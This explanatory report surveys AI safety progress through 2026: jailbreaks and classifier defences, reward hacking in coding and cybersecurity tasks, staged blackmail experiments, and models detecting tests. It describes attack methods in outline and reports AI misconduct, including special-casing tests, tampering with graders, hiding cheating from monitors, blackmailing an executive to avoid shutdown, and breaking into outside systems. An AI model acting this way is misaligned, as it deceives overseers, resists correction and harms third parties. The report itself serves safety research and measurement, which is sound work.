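Developers teach a model to refuse with examples of harmful requests, which can cover only a small part of what people might write. The model learned many languages, codes and styles during pre-training, and it may not recognize a harmful request in one that its safety training rarely included. Developers also reward the model for following instructions, which can conflict with refusing. Many jailbreaks therefore either disguise the request or make it part of a task the model has learned to carry out.

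Safety training also makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't rule them out. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. The model refused all 50 when they sent each request once. When they sent each one 100 times, an automated judge found a harmful answer to half of the requests, although some of the model's other replies were incoherent.

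### A second model that reads the conversation

Some developers therefore back up the main model's refusals with classifiers that filter requests and answers. An attacker then has to get past both systems at once, with a request that the classifiers allow and the main model can still interpret, and that produces a useful answer the classifiers don't flag. This works best if the main model and the classifiers are vulnerable to different attacks. For that reason, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, according to the model's July 2026 system card.

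A small classifier may not be able to interpret everything that the model it guards can. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the example of an attacker who uses a language or code that the main model can interpret but the classifier cannot. Theorists have also proved limits on what such filters can catch.

### From the first jailbreaks to a strong safeguard

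Users published jailbreaks for ChatGPT within days of its release on November 30, 2022. They wrote these prompts by hand, and when one stopped working they wrote another. In July 2023, researchers led by Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University automated the work with a program that searched for text that would jailbreak a model when added to a request. The program used gradients to guide its search, much as earlier attacks on image classifiers had. Text found by attacking open-weight models also worked on some commercial chatbots.

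In January 2025, Anthropic reported a much stronger defense in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its researchers wrote a list of rules, the "constitution", describing allowed and disallowed content. A language model used the rules to write many examples of both, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the main model's answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

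To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic gave 183 people ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks over two months. However, the prototype refused many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

Anthropic then tested a revised version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against the guarded one. The classifiers raised the product's refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to attack it. Four of the 339 participants got the model to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

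Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That was nearly 30 months after the first ChatGPT jailbreaks and 22 months after the automated attack. Companies had used simpler filters earlier, but Anthropic's classifiers were probably the first deployed safeguard backed by published evidence that it could withstand thousands of hours of adaptive attacks with so few failures.

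*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs less computation. A quick check screens every conversation, partly by examining the main model's internal activity, and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The larger classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, which helps when an answer looks harmless on its own. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary requests, and testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it.

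### Published attacks on newer models

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied eleven published attack methods to 60 harmful questions and sent the resulting prompts to four Llama models and eight GPT models. Overall, the attacks succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was clearest within a single model family. Some attacks failed on small models because the models did not follow the complicated instructions, rather than because their safeguards were better.

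This is good evidence that developers have made published attacks less effective, but much weaker evidence about new ones, because developers can read the papers and add the attacks to their training or tests. KataGo learned to beat all its earlier attackers and then lost to a new one, and adaptive attacks broke a set of language model defenses in 2025.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer worked and also ran new automated attacks, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company chose these tests itself and may have trained Astra on similar attacks, so the improvement against unfamiliar attacks could be smaller.

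Newer models do not become safer just because they are more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks and found that the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them.

### How judges change the success rate

Researchers usually use a software judge to decide whether each attack succeeded, and the choice of judge can greatly change the result. Huang and colleagues collected 330 answers to jailbreak prompts that contained no obvious refusal and labeled them by hand. They counted an answer as a success only if it understood the harmful question and answered it completely. They then gave the same answers to judges from earlier studies. The shares below are calculated from the error rates they reported.

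| Judge | How it decides | Share counted as successful |
|---|---|---|
| People | Look for a complete answer to the harmful question | 22% |
| JailbreakRadar | Tends to accept any answer that sounds willing | 92% |
| HarmBench | Asks a language model whether the attack worked | 34% |
| StrongREJECT | Scores refusal, detail and persuasiveness | 8% |
| I-FSJ | Looks for refusal phrases, then applies a safety filter | 0% |

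Huang and colleagues' own judge matched the human labels on 97% of the answers, but the comparison favored it because they had also chosen the labeling rule.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap for attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases rated 96.0% of these attacks successful, while a language model that checked how specific and convincing the answers were rated 2.7% successful. On one of the three models tested, 31 of 50 final answers merely translated the request back into English. But the judge that seems stricter does not always give the lower figure. For attacks based on fictional scenarios, the language model judge counted 37.3% as successful, while a classifier trained on human preferences counted none.

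Measured success rates also depend on the number of attempts. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than another's, but 50 points lower after they changed how many attempts each attack could make and how it searched. A fall in success rates from one paper to another may therefore come from a different judge or fewer attempts. The trend that Huang and colleagues found is more reliable in this respect because they used the same judge and prompts for all twelve models.

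### Tests by expert attackers

Experts who adapt their attacks provide a harder test. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the safeguards of one, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the other's took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort.

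AISI does not name the two systems, so the comparison does not show how much any one company improved. Seven hours of expert work is not much for a well-funded group, although AISI expects a novice to need far longer. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems.

AISI later took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cybersecurity request in the test, The Decoder reported. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked.

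The research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four models under the same conditions in July 2026. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its software combined known types of attack in many ways and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal attack.

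In FAR.AI's tests, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all areas and $24 for cybersecurity alone, while jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its software would cost more than $14,000. The estimates are for an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI held back some attacks, so an expert might succeed for less. Even so, the differences between companies are large, and FAR.AI says that every weakness it found is of a known type that some developer already defends against.

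### Jailbreak reports for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Soon afterward, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards, but Anthropic said the examples did not prove a real jailbreak, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of the report, the US government applied export controls to the model on June 12, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. Anthropic then trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned with the classifier on July 1, nineteen days after the government's order.

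According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. If so, the response was large for a minor failure. The 99% figure covers only one technique. The new classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

The dispute led Anthropic and its partners to draft a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with "Critical" as the highest level. Anthropic says the score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

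In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This does not rule out less severe ones, including a powerful jailbreak that is hard to discover. The company wrote that it did not expect its classifiers to be perfect. An internal automated attacker, which could make 400 attempts per task and return to an earlier point in the conversation, did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

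Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, its testers produced an exploit by dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the dangerous steps. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from a third company, Gray Swan, obtained useful information on two of 200 questions. The results are encouraging, but Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of testing is short compared with the 3,000 hours of attacks on the 2025 prototype.

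Developers have a reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attack that needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would be slow and expensive. The argument is weaker when a single answer could do serious harm.

### The cost of false alarms

A stricter classifier stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A classifier that catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the other requests would stop 95 attacks and block about 10,000 harmless requests. More than 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless. If the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.1% of the other requests, it would still block about ten harmless requests for every attack it stopped.

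At the same volume, the 0.38-point increase in refusals that Anthropic reported in January 2025 would mean about 3,800 extra refusals a day. The 0.05% rate for the later system would mean about 500.

For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted more false alarms, setting the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the limit would still not reach the most dangerous material. VKTR reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. Even so, the founder of a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models said the interruptions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

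Later versions blocked far fewer requests. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If a user saw both reductions in full, cybersecurity blocks would fall to about 16% of their original level and biology blocks to about 9%.

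Some of the drop in blocks came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, so blocks would have fallen even if the classifiers had become no more accurate. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. False alarms disrupt users less than outright refusals would, because a less capable Claude model answers the blocked request.

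OpenAI trained its models to refuse fewer harmless questions, a behavior separate from its classifiers. In tests on harmless questions about advanced biology, GPT-5.4 refused 30.4%, GPT-5.5 refused 8.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1%. The share of the most dangerous biology requests that the model handled safely also fell, from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That seems a reasonable trade-off if the classifiers catch most of the dangerous requests that the model now lets through.

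### Other harmful requests and open-weight models

The strongest classifiers cover only a few subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests for leading developers, Davies said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have put more work into preventing catastrophic misuse, and AISI adds that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to block without inconveniencing other users.

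Newer models do not always handle ordinary harmful requests better. Without its classifiers or the standing instructions that Anthropic's app adds, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 94.67% of clearly harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. It also scored lower than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 often refused the main request in these questions but then gave related practical details. Anthropic graded these answers strictly. With the app's instructions, Fable 5.1's score rose to 99.53%.

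Jailbreaks therefore count as reduced for biological and cybersecurity requests to the products with the strongest safeguards. For many other requests, published attacks work less often than they used to, but an expert may still need only minutes to find one that works.

The failure has not been fixed for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifier. AISI reports early evidence that filtering the training data can help, but it is not yet clear how well this works in practice. In December 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would delay public access to a dangerous ability by less than a year.

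## Developers' figures and outside tests on reward hacking and blackmail

Reward hacking happens without an attacker, as did the blackmail that researchers provoked in staged office scenarios in 2025. Developers test for both behaviors and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and outsiders have begun running similar tests. In both sets of results, the best models of late 2026 appear to cheat less than earlier ones, but the size of the improvement differs. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use.

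### A program that passes its tests and does not work

Suppose a shop charges $3 plus $1 per kilogram to send a parcel. A developer asks a model for a function that calculates the price and checks the result with three tests, for parcels of 1, 2 and 10 kilograms. The model writes this:

```
def postage(kg):
    if kg == 1: return 4
    if kg == 2: return 5
    if kg == 10: return 13
```

All three tests pass, so an automatic grader gives full marks, but the function returns nothing for a 3-kilogram parcel. Programmers call this special-casing the tests. If it happens during reinforcement learning, training makes such answers more likely, because they score the same as a working program.

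In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment where a model can pass the check without solving the problem. The model must combine a given set of numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, a correct answer is 2 × 3 + 7. The model can also edit the file that states the problem and the file that checks the answer. It could change the target to 12 and answer 2 + 3 + 7, or rewrite the check to approve everything. Khalifa and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if the answer passed the check but did not solve the original problem.

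Only two of eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning was their only extra training. The researchers then trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the same reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the check, including cheats that o4-mini had produced unprompted, which made up about 1.2% of the set. After both stages, one model that had not cheated before cheated on 96% of problems. It also began to special-case tests in an unrelated set of programming exercises, where its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%.

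### From a boat race to coding agents

The best-known early demonstration of reward hacking comes from a boat-racing game. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners by rewarding it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet the program scored about 20% more than human players on average.

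Reward hacking reached commercial coding tools when developers began training large models on programming tasks with automatic tests. In February 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote special cases into its code to pass tests, and said it had partly mitigated this before release. In May, it said its next models, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially susceptible to them.

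A developer reported a deployed countermeasure about eight years and two months after the boat race, and a measured reduction three months after that. For most of that time, nobody sold a coding agent that could cheat in this way, so the interval shows how much warning developers had rather than how fast they responded.

### Repairing the test environment

A developer can remove the shortcut a model exploits instead of changing the model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as searching a large log file for certain entries. Solving that task honestly took about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file where the grader kept the answers and copied them, which took two steps.

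Thaman then hid the grader's files, protected the scoring programs from changes, checked each step of the work and varied the intermediate results. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed 82.8% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.2% before these measures.

The remaining risk is greater on hard problems. When Thaman made the tasks more laborious without adding new ways to cheat, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Claude increase is too small to mean much alone, but the rise across all 13 models suggests that a low exploit rate on easy tasks doesn't reliably predict a low rate on long, difficult ones.

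A repair can also block one way of getting the answers but leave another, as happened with the software flaws that Stone studied. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, found that agents often solved real programming problems by looking up the finished solution in the project's version history. In one task, a repair blocked the recorded command, but a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Luo and colleagues recommend running fresh agents after every repair instead of only replaying the old exploit.

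These repairs help a developer that controls the training tasks, because a model is less likely to learn a shortcut that is never rewarded, but they do not protect a customer whose own project has weak tests.

### Penalties and cleaner training data

Developers can also lower the reward for cheating. In the scheme that Khalifa and colleagues tested, an honest solution earns 1, a failure earns 0, and a detected cheat earns 1 − p, where p is the penalty. If a model can solve a problem honestly with probability s, honest work earns s on average. A cheat that always passes the check therefore pays better whenever

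s < 1 − p

With the largest penalty in the study, p = 0.75, cheating still earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on problems that the model would solve less than a quarter of the time. This may be one reason cheating comes back on hard tasks. A full penalty would remove the incentive only if the detector never missed a cheat.

Penalties brought cheating below 20% in the model most prone to it, and its honest performance recovered. Training with a strict instruction not to touch the tests also suppressed cheating, but the model stopped solving problems at all. Removing the cheats from the sample solutions before training worked best, with cheating near zero and about 78% of problems solved honestly. This method required checking every sample against the real goal, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for a large software project.

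A model can learn to hide its cheating if the penalty depends on what a monitor notices. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model penalized this way kept cheating but stopped mentioning its intention in its written reasoning. Theorists have also proved that simplified measures of success can almost always be gamed in some way.

### Inoculation prompting

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat on code leads to other misconduct. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Claude's real training that they knew were exploitable. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and sabotage code meant for safety research, although nobody had trained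 it to do any of these things.

Their most surprising remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds a line to the training prompt saying that the shortcut is allowed. A model rewarded for breaking a rule may learn to break rules generally, and permitting the shortcut is meant to keep what it learns narrower. With this line, the model still cheated on more than 99% of the exploitable tasks, but the broader misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

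Anthropic said it had begun using inoculation prompting to train Claude, so this mitigation moved from research to production unusually quickly. Its effect on the released models is hard for outsiders to judge because they cannot compare them with versions trained without it. The technique is meant to keep cheating from spreading to other behavior, not to stop the cheating itself.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether telling a model to exploit a loophole during training, and dropping the instruction afterward, would stop it from cheating. Cheating nearly disappeared, but honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered. Penalties and cleaner data gave better results in that environment.

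### Instructions and a way to report a broken task

A company that uses someone else's model cannot retrain it, but it can change the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Without special instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's files. Instructions that listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more under some of the instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

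Sometimes the problem is the wording of the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to play chess to measure "your ability". Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang added that the model's own ability meant what it could work out by its own thinking, Astra used the program in none of five games. A model that treats its tools as part of its ability has arguably misread an unclear instruction, although Astra's failure to disclose the program is harder to excuse.

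Models also cheat when a task has no honest solution. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, chose nine programming problems with faulty tests, which rejected correct answers or contained wrong ones. Eight models worked on the problems with and without two additions, a written policy against cheating and a tool for reporting a suspected fault to someone independent. Each row below covers 360 runs.

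| What the model had | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 5.3% |

With both additions, only two of the eight models still cheated, both of them Gemini models. The models solved about as many problems as before. The change is easy to make, but the test used only nine problems, with baseline cheating rates from 2.5% to 77.5%, so the average might differ considerably on another set.

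In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test were given exercises that were impossible as set up. According to Gomez, they looked for workarounds instead of reporting the faults, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model repository, through several previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI named "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one cause and proposed rewarding agents in training for identifying broken tasks and stopping. It also concluded that its existing monitors would have flagged the activity more than a day before the break-in, but it had not been running them on those tests.

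### Developers' figures beside outsiders'

Anthropic tests its models on impossible coding tasks, which they can pass only by cheating. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, cheated on 37.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Opus 4.6. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had trained "by essentially all available measures". That claim is compatible with the high cheating rate because it only compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's other models.

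Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data and tests, examined 3,810 successful runs by different models. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, they counted a task as violated if a model deliberately cheated in any successful attempt.

| Developer | Earlier model | Middle model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
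| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Until the latest models, cheating generally rose from one release to the next. The sharp fall afterward is encouraging, but Luo and colleagues do not attribute it to better alignment. The runs came from different setups, and a model could look up a solution only if its setup gave it access to the version history or the internet. The latest models also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, and the study counted violations only on tasks a model passed. That explains little of Anthropic's improvement, because Fable 5 had committed violations on 67% of the tasks that both it and Fable 5.1 passed. Astra had no violations in 96 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

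In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provided a more uniform comparison, testing 20 models for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that they do not end up in training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

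OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, the highest. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Differences this large between companies suggest that developers could prevent much of the remaining cheating with methods that some of them already have.

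In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) reported results from another outside test of the two Anthropic models, an unfinished benchmark by Goodhart Labs. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. The other test found no difference between them, so neither test gives a general cheating rate for either model.

The disagreement may come partly from different judgments about what counts as cheating. When peralice first read the runs that the automatic grader had flagged, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers the model said its solutions used were different from the ones in its code. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids such judgments by planting shortcuts in its tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses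 them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that the behavior persisted in mid-2026. It tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Most of them would not admit it when asked.

### How far to trust a system card

Developers choose which tests to include in a system card, which version of the model to test and how to grade the answers. They do publish unwelcome results. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. But if a company changes a test between releases, readers may be unable to tell whether the model improved or the test got easier.

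Some cards include a summary by outside testers, but this is a weaker check than it seems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research and contributed a summary to its card. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR's observations dated from September 23, almost seven weeks before publication, and relied partly on information Anthropic supplied. METR disclosed all of this.

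Outside tests also have faults, since many are small and researchers often publish them within days of a model's release. peralice called the Fable 5.2 results very tentative. Findings are most reliable when they hold across several tests by different people. By that standard, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat less than their mid-2026 predecessors on the kinds of tasks testers use. No one has shown that they have stopped cheating, so reward hacking counts as reduced.

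### The blackmail tests of 2025

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

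The researchers had arranged the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. They showed that models could resort to blackmail without being asked to, but did not estimate how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

Earlier work that Gomez describes tested ten models in a blackmail scenario, with and without a channel for raising their concerns. The channel reduced the rate of harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21% without any change to the models. A company that deploys an assistant could add one without waiting for a new model, though the channel might be less effective with a model trying to avoid shutdown if nobody acted on the reports.

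In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although the training examples were very different from the test. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

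That last comparison is a reason for caution about any near-zero score, because a developer that trains on material similar to a well-known test can nearly eliminate the behavior on that test without changing it elsewhere. The blackmail scenario has been public since 2025, so later models' training data may also include descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues' better methods are more convincing because they worked with training material unlike the test, but they also need to work in situations that nobody at Anthropic designed.

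Anthropic researcher Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which showed that some kinds of training carry over better than others, but it means a near-zero score on one set of scenarios is poor evidence about the rest. Blackmail counts as reduced in the staged tests, about a year after the demonstration. Whether the training has changed anything in real use is unknown, because nobody had measured how often blackmail occurred there beforehand.

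### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, may affect whether the model resorts to blackmail. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the belief caused the behavior.

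peralice ran a more direct experiment on reward hacking. In one environment with an obvious temptation to cheat, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. This was a single environment, and the line may have worked partly as a hint to behave well.

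If the effect is general, it can create an improvement that exists only on paper. Suppose that two successive models both cheat in 34% of runs that they take for real work and in 7% of runs that they recognize as tests. If a model recognizes a share q of the test runs, its measured rate is

(1 − q) × 34% + q × 7%

An older model that recognizes 20% of the tests as tests would have a cheating rate of 28.6%, and a newer one that recognizes 80% would have a rate of 12.4%. The published rate would fall by more than half even though customers would see as much cheating as before.

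Models do seem to be recognizing tests more often. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during automated audits and counted how often awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. This happened in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 but has more permissive safeguards (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

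Meta's model Muse Spark showed in its reasoning that it recognized tests, calling scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and naming two testing organizations, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, another LessWrong post. Mythos Preview sometimes recognized a test and changed its behavior without writing anything about it, so a tester who read only its reasoning would have missed this. METR had already named evaluation awareness as its main concern about Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6, and it gave a rating of "Uncertain" to the claim that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals.

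Developers cannot easily train away models' recognition that they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a researcher described a training run meant to reduce scheming. The team had removed every example in which a model mentioned being in a test, but such mentions still became more common during training. Punishing models for these mentions might only make them stop writing them down.

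### What would answer the doubt

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did so, its ability to recognize tests would not distort the results. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives the share of transcripts in which awareness of being tested affected a choice, but hardly any estimate of whether that awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much.

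A developer could estimate this by running each test twice, once with strong signs of a test and once with as few as possible, and publishing both rates. The gap between 34% and 7% is an example. The higher figure could still be too low, because an ordinary test environment may look artificial to the model. More realistic files and tool responses would help.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a method for finding the internal activity associated with a model's awareness of being tested, then strengthening or weakening it while the model works. If the model cheats more when researchers suppress that activity, its original score understated how often it cheats. Anthropic included experiments of this kind in its card for Mythos Preview. Outsiders can run them on open-weight models but usually not on the leading closed ones, because the method requires access to the model's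 internal activity. Suppressing that activity may also disturb other abilities.

The best evidence would come from real work, where there is no test for the model to recognize. Public reports provide some of this evidence. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user complaints about misbehaving AI agents. A language model labeled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they cannot be used to calculate a rate without the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. A developer has that number and could, with its customers' permission, draw a random sample of coding sessions, have outside reviewers check whether the programs work, and repeat the exercise with its next model.

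## The ChatGPT sycophancy incident and measurements across many models

Sycophancy resembles reward hacking, except that it exploits flaws in people's judgment instead of in a test file. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so conspicuously that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers had measured sycophancy more than two years earlier, and a 2026 comparison of 102 models found it in all of them.

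### How approval training can reward agreement

To train a chatbot on people's ratings, developers usually have raters choose between two answers. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict these choices, and its scores serve as the reward in the chatbot's training.

Suppose a user asks why people lose most of their body heat through the head. One answer corrects the mistake, and another fluently explains the supposed fact. A rater who has never checked the claim may well choose the fluent explanation.

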